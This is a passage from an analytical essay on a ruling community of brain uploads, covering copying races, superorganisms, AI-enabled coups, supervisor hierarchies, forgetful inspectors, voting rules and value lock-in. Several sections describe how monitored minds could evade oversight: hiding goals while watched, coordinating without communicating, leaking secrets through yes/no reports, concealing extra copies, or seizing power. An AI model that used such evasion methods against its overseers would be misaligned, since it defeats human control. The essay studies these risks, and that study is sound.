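Growth is also a poor measure of what people fear most from a tyrant. Jones and Olken looked for changes in wars and civil wars after leaders died and found none, but wars were so rare in their sample that they could have missed an effect.

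The historical evidence is more alarming. Stalin, Hitler, Mao and Pol Pot caused enormous numbers of deaths in countries where no court, parliament or rival party could stop them. It is hard to know how much the lack of restraint contributed, because many such rulers came to power through wars or revolutions, which themselves make mass killing more likely. Historians also disagree about the death tolls. Their estimates for the famine under Mao range from about 15 million to more than 40 million, and they dispute how many of those deaths to count as killing.

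A small group can also be as brutal as a dictator. A committee of twelve largely governed France during the Terror of 1793 and 1794, when courts sentenced roughly 17,000 people to death. Its members could outvote one another, but that did little to protect anyone else. Elected governments have usually treated their own voters much better, yet several committed atrocities in colonies whose people had no vote. People outside a ruling community of uploads would be more like the people in those colonies than like the voters.

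### What a community of uploads would lack

Human rulers are also subject to limits that have nothing to do with their character or with how many of them share power. A community of uploads that ruled the world would escape most of these limits unless someone deliberately recreated them:

- People can sometimes leave a badly governed country and take their skills with them. If the community were a singleton, they would have nowhere to go.
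- Voters can remove a democratic leader. If eleven uploads voted only among themselves, nobody they ruled could remove any of them.
- Human rulers die. Jones and Olken counted 77 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, and Mao's death gave China a chance to change course. An upload with backups could survive for as long as somebody kept its computers running.
- Rulers need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to help. Wildschut and Insko point out that even a weak player can restrain a strong one over many rounds by punishing abuses, but this requires some control over what the strong player gets. Uploads that could copy themselves to do all the work might need nothing that people could withhold.

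## Whether a community of uploads would stay a community

Uploads that can copy themselves to do all the work may not need one another either. In a community of a hundred where every running mind has a vote, a member that doubled its copies every day while the others made none would have a majority after seven days, with 128 votes to 99. By the end of the second week it would have over 99% of the votes. In Hanna's community of eleven, it would have a majority after four days.

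Giving one vote to each person who was scanned would stop members from gaining votes by copying themselves, but 128 copies could still do far more work than one, or fight harder. Letting everyone make copies might not help for long either. If 99 members each doubled their copies every seven days and one member doubled every six, that member's copies would outnumber all the others after about nine months.

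Copies need computers, though. The 2026 memo on emulation and AI estimated that one upload would need about 20,000 AI chips, so 128 copies would need about 2.6 million. A member can win a copying race only by earning, borrowing or stealing computers faster than the others.

### Why self-sacrifice might win

In his 2010 paper, Shulman described superorganisms, groups of uploads whose members accept deletion for the group's aims. He argued that they would get much more work out of each computer than other uploads would.

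People work much better at some times than at others. A superorganism made of Hannas could save her state regularly and find the moment when she worked best, perhaps one morning after a good night's sleep. For each short job, it would start a copy from that moment, let her work for less than an hour, and delete her. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on short tasks. For a longer job, one copy would first learn the background, and the superorganism would then save her again and start many copies from there. Uploads who wanted to go on living would try to escape.

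He expected even larger gains from training experiments. The group could teach a million copies in different ways, keep whichever learned best, delete the rest, and start another round from the winner, so the gains would accumulate. Some teaching methods might work only on Hanna's mind, so rivals couldn't use them.

Saved states would also let the group know whom it could trust, because it could test copies of one state until it understood their loyalties, then start all its workers from that state.

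Some people might agree to live like this. Shulman cited a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers thought, or leaned towards thinking, that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone with that view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might be willing to die for a cause. Hanna might do it because she had promised, and if a thousand copies of her agreed in the morning to stop at noon, most of them probably would.

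Even a selfish founder would have a reason to make her copies care about each other. Suppose she makes two copies and cares equally about both. She gets more of what she wants if each copy cares as much about the other as about itself.

In a free market, employers would keep adding copies until wages fell to roughly the cost of running a copy. A group with a modest advantage could then outbid everyone else for computers, and uploads who lived on their wages could no longer pay for the computers they need to run. A country could forbid superorganisms, but Shulman expected economies of uploads to double in weeks, so a country that allowed them might soon be strong enough to disarm the others.

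He illustrated the military danger with two powers that can each destroy the other by striking first, although retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own population. In a society of individuals, everyone would face a 90% chance of death, which gives them a strong reason not to attack. The same threat might not deter a superorganism at all, because it deletes and replaces members every day and could replace the nine-tenths it lost. If it could double its numbers every two weeks (an invented figure), it would be back to full strength in under seven weeks.

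Shulman concluded that a takeover becomes easier, because copies of one saved state could staff an army, a police force and a civil service, with an official for every resident if necessary. The result could be a permanent tyranny. But he also concluded that uploads could avoid ruinous competition, because the same staff could enforce a liberal constitution, ban dangerous weapons and limit copying. He thought that even superorganisms that distrusted each other could keep a treaty by using joint teams of inspectors. Eleven superorganisms bound by such a treaty would preserve the eleven members' values, though most of the minds in them would live for only an hour or a day.

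### Law instead of loyalty

Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, accepted that copies of one well-trained upload would cooperate more easily, but only slightly. Strong loyalty is common at small scales but rare at large ones. The parts of one brain share aims more than the members of a species do, and a team at work is more united than a nation. Hanson expected a similar pattern among uploads, because the parts of a large group adapt to different conditions and keeping their values the same may take a lot of resources. Minds can also coordinate badly even when their values are identical.

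Restarting from one saved state would also slow innovation. If one Hanna spent five years on dams and another spent five years on sewers, it might be hard to merge what they had learned. A Hanna who had done a little of both would probably be worse at each.

Hanson thought uploads could get most of Shulman's benefits from property, contracts and trade. Before being copied, an upload could agree that its copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its computer. Farmers have long lived with a similar threat of starvation. Uploads would need property rights anyway to stop other people's copies from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rights among copies of one person would take little extra effort.

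Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes an economy of uploads. Employers train one upload for a job and copy it a million times, and the economy may double every few weeks. Copies of the same person form clans, while retired humans live off their investments. Hanson's *What if Cheap Emulations?* (2023) suggests that the transition to this economy would take less than ten years once it began. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, an upload that could no longer earn a living would be erased unless it had saved enough to retire and run at a very slow, cheap speed.

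Hanson's world of uploads would be plural, but it would depend on powerful clans continuing to respect the property of much weaker people. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* argues that the uploads would find a way to take the humans' income. It also points out that Hanson's uploads might live in a few enormous cities, which a few big bombs could destroy.

Hanson's reply is a good answer to the prediction that a single superorganism would fill the world. It is less reassuring for a community of eleven, where a clan would only have to outgrow ten others. His examples of loyalty failing at large scales also come from creatures that couldn't replace a disaffected colleague with an earlier copy of that colleague.

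### Whether one project could outrun the world

Hanson and Shulman argued about this in 2008. In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson (2008) expected dozens of groups to try uploading once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He doubted the leader would be much more than a year ahead, because there were few methods to try, success would attract huge investment, and technical secrets leak. The winner might become extremely rich, and its country might dominate the world as Britain once did, but he thought a takeover would require a powerful cartel or a strong world government.

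Shulman replied that copying an upload was an easy way to build a cartel. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, he imagined a project with a few thousand engineers of varying ability. Once an upload cost less to run than an engineer's salary, the project could stop hiring and make millions of copies of its best people. The copies would then improve the software so that the same computers could run more of them.

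He described this with three quantities: s, the research done so far, in researcher-years; h, the amount of hardware; and e, the number of uploaded researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Research accumulates at the rate ds/dt = h × e(s), where e rises as the researchers learn more. If doubling s doubles e, both keep doubling at regular intervals. If s must quadruple for e to double, e rises only at a constant rate. If e more than doubles each time s doubles, the doublings come faster and faster until growth meets some physical limit.

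In Shulman's equation, extra hardware changes only the timing of progress. A project with ten times the hardware makes the same improvements in a tenth of the time, whatever the shape of the curve, so the extra hardware would not turn slow progress into an explosion, as Shulman thought it could. It could still be decisive, because the project would make in one year the progress that an equally advanced rival would make in ten. Shulman expected a government to seize the technology and give the project much of the nation's computing power. If a private company somehow kept control, its uploads could earn money for hardware by writing books and games and selling them anonymously online.

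Hanson doubted that the copies would stay united: "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" He argued that a profit-seeking company would scan sane people with valuable skills, few of whom would be fanatically loyal. Shulman answered that a government would choose people for their loyalty, test their copies exhaustively and repeatedly restore them from saved states.

They also disagreed about how the losers in an upload economy would behave. Shulman imagined millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, living in a Google server farm. A new programming language makes them obsolete, and the company plans to replace them with copies of Bob, who knows it. The Alices might fight for their lives, and other uploads who feared the same fate might join them. If the owners had a reliable way to make the Alices accept being replaced, somebody could use it to build an obedient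 army.

Hanson replied that people with ordinary personalities have accepted early death and huge inequality in many poor societies, most of which were not totalitarian. He also suggested several ways to prevent revolts:

- Owners could replace obsolete uploads gradually, so that rebels would find it hard to choose a moment.
- They could train each clan in several trades, so that one new invention wouldn't wipe it out.
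- They could promise uploads a slow, cheap retirement.
- Other copies of Alice could own the computers and switch her off.

Hanson thought at least one method on this list would work without producing a world dictatorship. Shulman agreed that such methods could support many kinds of society, which worried him. For example, a device that lets an owner disable any upload that falls behind on rent would also be very useful to someone planning a coup.

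### What competition could remove

A community of uploads might avoid a takeover but still lose what made it valuable. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worried that competition among uploads could gradually eliminate everything we value about human life. Uploads might replace parts of their minds with standard software that worked better, until none of them was conscious. Or they might remain conscious but give up humour, friendship and music because rivals who never stopped working made more copies of themselves. *Ems Evolve* (2017) uses Bostrom's phrase for the result, a "Disneyland without children", but argues against being too afraid of it.

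Competition could change the makeup of a community of uploads even if nobody wanted it to. Suppose, in an invented example, that half of all uploads take an occasional evening off, while the other half never do and so earn 5% more each. The supply of computers is fixed, and each month the two groups rent them to run copies of themselves, in proportion to each group's total earnings. After five years, the uploads who never rest would outnumber the others by nearly 19 to one.

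Shulman added that competition could push uploads into accepting edits that made them more productive but risked driving them mad. In space, competing colonists might put nearly all their resources into spreading faster and leave almost nothing for lives worth living. A critic of Cole Wyeth's plan to upload many people raised a similar problem on Earth, where one company might run faithful copies of humans while another built minds that could hold a million things in working memory and no longer resembled people. Wyeth hoped that regulation would stop the second company, or that uploads would learn to improve themselves safely with almost no loss of speed.

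Constant work might not be miserable. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's later treatment, mentions that employers would probably choose people who like working, that happiness may help people work, and that uploads would avoid some present causes of unhappiness, such as injury. But competition would preserve happiness only as long as it gave uploads an advantage. All eleven members of Hanna's community could keep their votes and still edit themselves, one reasonable step at a time, into minds that nobody would have chosen. They could prevent this by agreeing to limit edits, but the agreement would have to bind every serious competitor, including those outside the community.

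### Stolen computers and stolen people

Hanson assumes that an upload who owns a computer can keep it. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that much of the risk depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Brain emulation is comparatively safe if people can enforce property rights in computing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal. The same applies inside a community, where a good hacker might steal the 2.6 million chips that an honest member would have to pay for before it could have 128 copies.

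Thieves could also steal the uploads. Shulman expected uploads to tempt thieves more than any software does today, because businesses spend far more on labour than on programs. Somebody who stole a copy of Hanna would get a good water engineer for the price of the electricity. They could also try ten thousand arguments on fresh copies of her, then use the one that worked to persuade the real Hanna, a member of the ruling community. With copies of six members, enough for a majority, they could prepare to sway a vote in the same way.

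Eckersley and Sandberg thought security should also determine how open the research is. If people can secure the computers that run uploads, sharing the methods makes everyone safer, but if those computers will inevitably be deeply insecure, sharing may add to the danger. They tentatively favoured open research and free software. Openness might help several groups to have uploads at about the same time, which would make it harder for one member or one country to dominate.

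AI has made their tentative view riskier to rely on. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* discusses Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability led the company to restrict access to it in April 2026. According to the post, rival models and eventually freely available ones will match it, which would let smaller groups disrupt important computer systems. Defenders can use such models too, and Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. But a community of uploads would have to keep attackers out indefinitely, because one successful theft could give someone else permanent possession of its members' minds.

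Eckersley and Sandberg also thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They suggested, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before anyone fully understands them, because more uploads would then exist at the start. A larger first group could contain more different people, though it would take longer to scan.

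### Could the others band together?

Wyeth expected that if some of the people uploaded under his plan turned out to be "evil sociopaths", the others would band together and enforce norms, as people do now.

How well this works depends on how soon the others notice. Suppose one of eleven uploads starts doubling its copies every day. If the other ten respond by copying themselves just as fast, they can keep their majority only if they start within about 3.3 days, when the culprit and its copies will number about ten (2^3.3 ≈ 10). In a community of a hundred, the others would have about 6.6 days. Making the community nine times as large only doubles the time because the culprit's numbers grow exponentially.

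A few days could be enough for fast minds, since 3.3 days would feel like nine years at 1,000 times human speed. But the culprit would be just as fast and could have planned for much longer, perhaps on computers the others didn't know about. The others would also have to agree that something was wrong. A member that was quietly making copies could say it needed help with its work, and ten people who had known it for centuries might believe it.

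People can band together against a tyrant today partly because the tyrant needs many of them, but AI could remove this protection. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that AI systems that outperform the best people at strategy, hacking and weapons design could replace soldiers and civil servants, so a small group, or even one person, might seize power in an established democracy. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to check their systems for secret loyalties and share the systems with several parties, and governments to buy important systems from more than one supplier.

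An upload could staff a government with copies of itself. Suppose a coup fails if any one of 1,000 people refuses to obey, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing (invented figures). The chance that all of them obey is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If the 1,000 are copies who always make the same choice, the chance is 99%.

This also weakens Hanson's argument that groups don't seize power because they depend on each other and can't know who would be next. If one member's copies did all the work of the other ten, that member would have no practical reason to keep them. Wyeth's critics made a similar point about uploads on private servers. A modern democracy is stable partly because its people could rise up, but uploads couldn't rise up if their owner could switch them off, so a government might have little reason to protect them.

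A staff of copies is useful only if the copies obey. A psychopath's copies would be psychopaths too, and each might want to be in charge. A commenter on *Shulman On Superorgs* argued that shared values are not enough, because a group of psychopaths, or of people who put the individual above everything, would gain little from being alike. Members must put the group's commands above their own lives, but they could disagree about everything else, so a superorganism could even include copies of several different people. According to Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala, if only some of a group's uploads were willing to sacrifice themselves, that subgroup would quickly dominate the group.

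A selfish member may therefore be easier to stop than a selfless one with a mistaken idea of what is good. Screening for malevolence would not catch the selfless one. Feygin and colleagues wanted candidates who care about everyone's welfare and relatively little about power, and such people might be unusually willing to be deleted for a good cause. Hanna would never plan a coup for her own benefit. But if a rival were about to switch on a dangerous AI and the other ten members kept arguing, she might make a few thousand copies of herself to deal with the emergency, and each copy would do as she had promised.

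## Rules and oversight inside a community of uploads

The other ten members could forbid Hanna from making those copies, however good her reasons. The rule would be useful only if they could tell when she had broken it and stop her before her copies outnumbered them. They would also need rules about editing, because an edit could change what a member wants without anyone noticing.

### Enhancing a few members at a time

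In his 2014 book, Bostrom proposed a way to control editing that he called institution design. He pointed out that a group's behaviour depends on how it is organised as well as on what its members want. In theory, a totalitarian state could survive even if every citizen hated it, because anyone who rebelled alone would be punished. Bostrom hoped that better organisation could keep a group of uploads decent even if some of them went wrong. He meant this as an extra safeguard for uploads who had good motives to begin with.

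In Hanna's community, it might work like this:

1. Engineers give two of the eleven a small edit, such as one that improves memory.
2. The other nine, who haven't had the edit, study the two for as long as they need.
3. If the nine are satisfied that the edit hasn't damaged anyone's values, they take it too, and the group moves on to the next small edit.
4. If they find damage, the two get no more edits and lose their say in important decisions. The group can also pause them or return them to a state saved before the edit.

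If engineers edited two of eleven uploads and the edit corrupted both, the two would have only two votes and would be only slightly cleverer than the other nine, so they would find it hard to take over. If engineers edited six at once, a bad edit could immediately produce a corrupted majority.

The plan depends on reliable tests. Bostrom warned that reviewers can check a test only on existing kinds of minds, but would have to use it on smarter ones. The edited members might also hide their goals while being watched.

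Some effects might appear late. If a harmful effect took ten years to appear on average, and was equally likely to appear in any year, a one-year trial would catch it about 10% of the time and a thirty-year trial 95% of the time. At 1,000 times human speed, thirty years would take eleven days, so a community would have time for long trials unless a rival was close behind. But waiting doesn't help if an effect depends on intelligence instead of time. For example, an edit might make people slightly better at justifying whatever they already want to do. This might be harmless at first and become dangerous ten edits later, when all eleven members would have it.

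Bostrom proposed keeping some of the original uploads unmodified and having them continue to review everyone else, with the power to reverse earlier edits. This could help catch gradual changes. Suppose, for example, that each edit removes 4% of a person's remaining compassion, and reviewers notice only differences greater than 5%. Reviewers who are always one edit behind would never object, and after twenty edits everyone would have 44% of their original compassion. Unmodified reviewers would object after the second edit, when the total loss reached about 8%.

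However, the unmodified reviewers would fall further behind with each edit. If each edit made people 10% more capable, the newest members would be nearly seven times as capable as the originals after twenty edits. The originals would remember what compassion looked like, but they might not be able to tell whether someone was faking it. A community therefore needs both kinds of reviewer, and even then it could miss changes that were too gradual for one kind to notice and too subtle for the other.

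Eleven people are too few to do all this reviewing, but saved copies of them could help. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests letting earlier saved states veto later edits after seeing their effects. First-day copies of all eleven could form a permanent review panel. A lone upload could delete its own saved copies, but a member of the community whose values had drifted couldn't delete the panel as long as the others controlled the files.

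### Could weaker minds control stronger ones?

A chain of reviewers, each watching minds slightly cleverer than their own, would put the least capable people in charge. Bostrom compared the humans at the top to a demented king. He thought such an arrangement would probably fail in an ordinary human society but might work for minds in software, because their supervisors could have enormous advantages.

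Bostrom imagined one police officer for every two workers, one special officer for every two police officers, and so on. A community with 1,024 workers would need 512 officers to watch them, 256 to watch those officers, and 1,023 supervisors altogether. If there are r supervisors for each person they watch, the supervisors add r/(1 − r) to the cost of running the workers, which is 100% if r is a half and 11% if r is a tenth. He left open whether supervisors would also have to watch people two levels below them, which would take more of their time.

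Supervisors could see everything their subordinates did, listen to their thoughts, and pause, reward or delete them. They could also test subordinates by offering them a chance to join a conspiracy in a simulation. Supervisors would be hidden, as if behind one-way glass, so subordinates couldn't study them or talk to them freely. This separation would be especially useful against persuasion. In the experiment by Morgan and Tindale, one person who wanted to betray outsiders often won over the rest of a group, and a much cleverer person would presumably do so more often.

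Bostrom thought these controls might not make anyone safer, because a more complicated system has more ways to fail. For example, superintelligent minds might coordinate without communicating, by predicting what the others would do. Copies of the same person would find this easy. If a thousand copies of Hanna were workers and another thousand were police, a worker could start a revolt when she knew a police copy would sympathise. It would be safer for each member's copies to watch another member's copies.

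The supervisors at the top are a harder problem because nobody watches them. If the last supervisor were one copy of Hanna, she would in effect be a lone upload with a very large staff. The eleven could hold that position jointly or give it to ordinary people, but Bostrom acknowledged that power might corrupt whoever ran such a hierarchy.

### Inspectors who forget

Shulman designed his joint monitoring teams for two countries that distrust each other, each governed by copies of one person. Every team would include copies from both countries and run inside a program with publicly readable code that protected the inspectors from tampering. The inspectors would jointly check the information reaching them, and each would have a separate way to alert the world. Their messages would be public and short, to prevent secret codes. The inspectors would also regularly return to their saved states and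 forget what they had seen, so a country could admit them to its most secret sites without worrying that they would help an enemy attack it.

In the community of eleven, a team with one copy of each of the other ten could search Hanna's computers for extra copies of her. If each inspector independently had a 50% chance of missing them (an invented figure), all ten would miss them about 0.1% of the time. If the inspectors were ten copies of a single colleague, the chance that all ten would miss them might still be 50%. Even ten different people could all miss the same thing, because they would be looking at the same information.

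Hanson expects police in an upload economy to work in a similar way. A temporary copy would read someone's private files, report only whether it had found a crime, and then end. An inspector who reported once a day could still use these yes-or-no answers to leak a 256-digit binary password in less than nine months. But about half of the reports would have to say that Hanna had broken the rules, and the other members would soon notice that most of the accusations were false.

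Shulman doesn't discuss the drawbacks of forgetting. An inspector who always starts from the same state never learns from experience, while Hanna can learn what that inspector tends to overlook. The inspector also can't notice gradual changes across visits. A public log of each inspection would help with this, and using several saved states in an unpredictable order would make the inspectors harder to study.

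Inspectors can't search a computer that nobody has declared. Bostrom and Shulman concluded that society would have to be able to monitor any hardware capable of running a digital mind, including privately owned computers. They also warned that encryption might make some things easier to hide. A few thousand copies would be hard to hide if each needed thousands of chips, but it would be much easier if an edit let a copy run on far less hardware.

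Another possibility is what Bostrom and Shulman call a treaty bot, an AI that enforces an agreement. Two parties could build one together, but this would fail if one could hide a flaw that the other couldn't find. Instead, the less skilled party could build the bot, if it were able to, and let the more skilled party inspect it. This is a good reason to keep the eleven at roughly the same level. If one member were several edits ahead, the others might never be able to trust any program that member had worked on.

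### Votes for copies

Bostrom and Shulman argue that when people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the production of minds. Hanson also thinks one vote per running copy, which rewards whoever copies fastest, would work badly. He considers it feasible to weight votes by speed, so that someone running twice as fast has twice the vote, but that would need intrusive monitoring. A commenter on *Ideas wanted*, an online post about democracy among uploads, pointed out that weighting by speed would also give more votes to whoever could afford more computing power.

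The essay *3. Uploading* favours giving one vote to each original biological person. All of that person's copies would share the vote, as would the original if they survived the scan. In a community uploaded from eleven people, Hanna would have one-eleventh of the vote whether she ran one copy or a million.

The copies still need a way to share their vote. They could let the majority among them decide how to cast it, or each copy could cast a fraction of the vote. Suppose a proposal has 51% support in six of the eleven families of copies and none in the other five. If each family's majority decides its vote, the proposal passes by six to five, but if the copies cast fractions, it gets only 6 × 0.51 = 3.06 votes out of eleven, or about 28%. Fractions are better at preventing a small minority from ruling everyone else.

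Rules that give all copies of one person a single shared vote become less fair as the copies grow apart. Suppose a community includes a hundred copies of an upload named Hanna. At first they have the same opinions, and one vote among them seems about right. After two centuries of separate lives, they might be different people in most of the ways that matter in politics, but each would still have a hundredth of the vote of a member who never made a copy.

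The community could give more votes to copies as they diverged. For example, it could use the formula for independent errors to give a family of k copies k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) votes, where φ is now the average correlation between their opinions. A hundred copies would have about 1.1 votes if φ were 0.9 and about 9.2 if it were 0.1. But this would reward copies for pretending to disagree. They could argue about parks and music for years, then vote together on the one question they cared about. Commenters on *Ideas wanted* thought any test of divergence would be easy to cheat. One added that if a government told copies how they had to differ politically, the election would be pointless because the government could set the policy directly.

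The commenters also suggested making copies wait for a vote, as children do. The wait would have to be in calendar time, because eighteen subjective years at 1,000 times human speed would pass in less than a week, and Hanna could still win an election by copying herself two weeks before it. Eighteen calendar years would feel like 18,000 to her copies, though sharing Hanna's vote in the meantime would make the wait more bearable.

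Any of these rules needs a penalty for illegal copying. One commenter proposed transferring the offender's rights and property to the copy. Another replied that an upload might not care which version of itself had them. Bostrom and Shulman suggested limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even though their lives would matter just as much as other people's.

### Limits on speed, copying and editing

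Fair votes would do little to protect members if one of them could overpower the rest. *3. Uploading* therefore argues for restricting most of the advantages uploads have over people with bodies, except perhaps harmless ones such as keeping a backup. Its main reason is that uploads would be no better aligned with each other than people are. Someone who had raised their IQ to 1,000 would still be at the mercy of an upload with Stalin's morals and an IQ of 10,000. Uploads who wanted the restricted advantages might have to give up mental privacy or accept close supervision.

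A single limit on computing power could restrict both speed and copying. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an upload is proportional to its speed over a very wide range, so a hundred copies at 1,000 times human speed would need about as much hardware as a thousand copies at 100 times. Each of the eleven could have the same allowance of computing power and divide it between speed and copies as they liked. Inspectors would have to count chips, which is easier than finding out what every mind is doing.

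Editing minds needs a separate rule, because an improved mind might get far more done with the same chips. The community could require everyone except the unmodified reviewers to stay within one edit of each other. That would slow the group to the pace of its most cautious member, unless the group overruled that member or left them behind.

*3. Uploading* calls for a trustworthy AI legal system, at least twice as smart as the smartest upload, to enforce these limits, and concludes that people must learn to align AI before it is safe to upload anyone. If that is right, there is little point in using uploads to avoid the problem of aligning AI. Bostrom's hierarchy would remove the need to align AI first, but only if supervisors can make up for lower intelligence with more power over those they watch. No one has tested this on minds cleverer than their supervisors in every way.

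The ten other members could also enforce the rules themselves. They would need police who ran as fast as Hanna did, since even daily inspections would be years apart for her. They would also need penalties that worked on people willing to be deleted, since a copy of Hanna who expected to end at noon would not fear punishment that afternoon. Bostrom and Shulman suggested directing penalties at a group's goals or at whoever created its members. The community could tell Hanna that if she made illegal copies, it would take away her vote and undo whatever the copies had achieved.

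### Is it wrong to reset a mind?

All these designs involve doing things to uploads that would be shocking if done to people with bodies. Salamon compared the careful testing and placing of uploads to the Panopticon, a prison designed to let a guard watch every inmate, and thought moral objections might prevent such measures.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, illustrate how an emulation could be mistreated with the story of Emma, whom a fictional company builds from thousands of brain scans. The company erases her memories, makes her believe she has escaped, edits her when she makes bad choices, and deletes many of her copies. Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in the story: creating her for such a life, destroying her copies, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, spying on her, exploiting her labour, confining her, stunting her abilities,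 and denying her any political voice. Most of these wrongs could easily occur in Bostrom's hierarchy.

Bradley and Saad argue that the company can't justify the deletions as self-defence, because most of the copies it deleted were no immediate threat and it created the danger itself. They compare the deletions to assassinating innocent scientists because they could misuse what they know. Giving Emma enough pleasure to outweigh her suffering wouldn't make it right to harm her either, just as having once helped a colleague get a pay rise doesn't make it right to punch her. A later Emma's pleasant life also doesn't compensate an earlier Emma whom the company deleted.

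Hanna would be better off than Emma in one respect, because she could help write the rules and her ten colleagues would live under the same ones. Bostrom suggested using only volunteers, giving them comfortable surroundings and plenty of rest, and letting them withdraw at any time. The community would store those who withdrew and promise to restart them in much better conditions when the danger was over. But it couldn't let a member leave with a dangerous edit, so those who withdrew might have to be switched off for an unknown length of time. Bostrom and Shulman add that consent is not enough if an unusually obedient person can make a million copies who will agree to anything.

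How bad a reset is depends partly on how much it erases. An inspector who is reset after an hour loses only that hour's memories, and Hanson expects most uploads to regard the end of a short-lived copy as something they chose not to remember. Bradley and Saad think that deleting a copy can destroy a distinct person, a view that is more convincing when the copy has lived for a long time. If the nine reviewers decided after a thirty-year trial that Hanna's edit had damaged her, a reset would erase thirty years of friendships and work, and she might beg them not to do it. Pausing her would be kinder, because the community could restart her once it was safe. Bostrom and Shulman think that people restricted for public safety may also be owed compensation.

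Moral scruples about how uploads are treated could also make them more dangerous. Bostrom worried that such scruples would slow research on what motivates uploads, so that someone might make uploads superintelligent before anyone had learned to test their values. A less scrupulous project might also take the lead. But a cruel community would be dangerous too, because its members would have good reason to revolt. If the community promised to restart its paused members and never did, a member who found out would probably conclude that she owed it nothing.

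If uploads had a revolution every 200 subjective years (an invented figure) and ran at 1,000 times human speed, biological humans would see one every 73 days. Bostrom and Shulman concluded that human security would require a far more stable peace than any society has had. A commenter on *3. Uploading* suggested that a government could switch off troublemakers or copy them less often. That might work against a few rebels, but it would give everyone else another grievance.

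### Shared law or shared values?

Hanson thinks people worry too much about the values of powerful newcomers. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he argues that most people who had to move to another country would look for a place where they could prosper and had little reason to fear thieves, without checking how its citizens answer surveys about values. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he argues that countries have reduced war and theft mainly by making commitments and monitoring each other, and that sympathy contributed little. He advises living among the newcomers and using the same institutions for everyone. He was writing about robots, but the argument also applies to uploads, who could live under shared rules without agreeing about God or promises.

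It is also easier to check whether someone follows the law than what their values are. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* uses companies as an example. It is hard to find out whether a company gives its workers proper toilet breaks, and nearly impossible to find out whether its decisions about them are the best ones for everybody. Similarly, inspectors could count Hanna's copies much more easily than they could measure her kindness.

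*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why people might keep obeying a law even if they didn't care about each other. If everyone in a large group commits to defending whoever is attacked, a robber has to win over a majority, and anyone the robber approaches might report the plot. Hanson's point that nobody knows who would be next also applies, because one successful robbery makes another easier.

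This protection is much weaker in a small group. Suppose Hanna wants to seize power, and each person she approaches has an independent 10% chance of reporting her (an invented figure). In a community of eleven, she needs five allies, and the chance that none of them reports her is 59%. In a community of 101, she needs fifty, and the chance falls to about 0.5%.

Obvious divisions make plots easier, because people can guess who will take which side without discussing it. Bostrom's design would create such a division by giving edited and unedited members different rights. If members took turns being edited first, the division would weaken, since nearly everyone would have been on both sides. The division between uploads and people with bodies would be harder to weaken, though shared courts, friendships and business partnerships would help.

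If one member became more powerful than all the others combined, the law would restrain that member no better than it would restrain a lone upload, and everyone else's safety would depend on that member's values. If power were roughly equal, ordinary people could be safe despite having almost no power, but only while most uploads feared that a law that failed to protect ordinary people might soon fail to protect uploads too.

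## How an early choice could become permanent

If the eleven uploads agree on good laws, people will want those laws to last, but bad laws could last just as long. An early superintelligence might be able to deliberately cause lock-in, a state in which some feature of the world, such as whose values prevail, becomes fixed for a very long time.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give a more exact definition in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). A feature becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is quite uncertain beforehand and much less so afterwards. They are especially concerned about global value lock-in, after which the values of the people or machines in power all fall within a much smaller range than was possible before, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever leave that range.

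This definition doesn't require change to be impossible. If Hanna ruled the world and could change her mind about people who break promises, but almost certainly never would, her view of them would be locked in.

### How it would work

Finnveden and colleagues, writing mainly about AI of roughly human ability, argued that a regime could last for millions of years if it could store its values without error, find agents to carry them out faithfully, and resist everyone else.

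Writing is a poor way to store values because we can't ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, what they think about a technology that didn't exist in their time. A future regime could store whole minds and wake them to ask. It could also keep several copies of each mind and correct copying errors by using the version of each digit that most copies share. If each copy of a digit has an independent chance of one in 1,000 of being wrong (an invented figure), the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of eleven about five times in ten quadrillion. If the copies were kept on several continents, some would survive any local fire or earthquake.

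Faithful agents are harder to guarantee, because a mind that does useful work has to learn, and learning can change what it wants. Finnveden and colleagues suggested waking several fresh copies of the original mind for each important decision and explaining the situation differently to each. If the copies' verdicts depended on the order of the arguments, something irrelevant would be influencing them. A regime that feared change enough could also forbid any line of thought that led the copies astray, or stop philosophy altogether.

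Loyal machines would protect the regime from strikes and mutinies, but the regime would still have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, growing into a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it didn't control.

Finnveden and colleagues were confident that a society could store its values and resist outsiders, but less confident that it could build agents that would faithfully pursue those values. They thought stability for millions of years would be easiest for a society willing to stagnate, and that a society could more likely than not be made to last a trillion years unless it met aliens. These are claims about feasibility, and the researchers did not predict that anyone would do it.

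In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), Will MacAskill responds to the view that the effects of our choices, short of extinction, will fade over time. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover.

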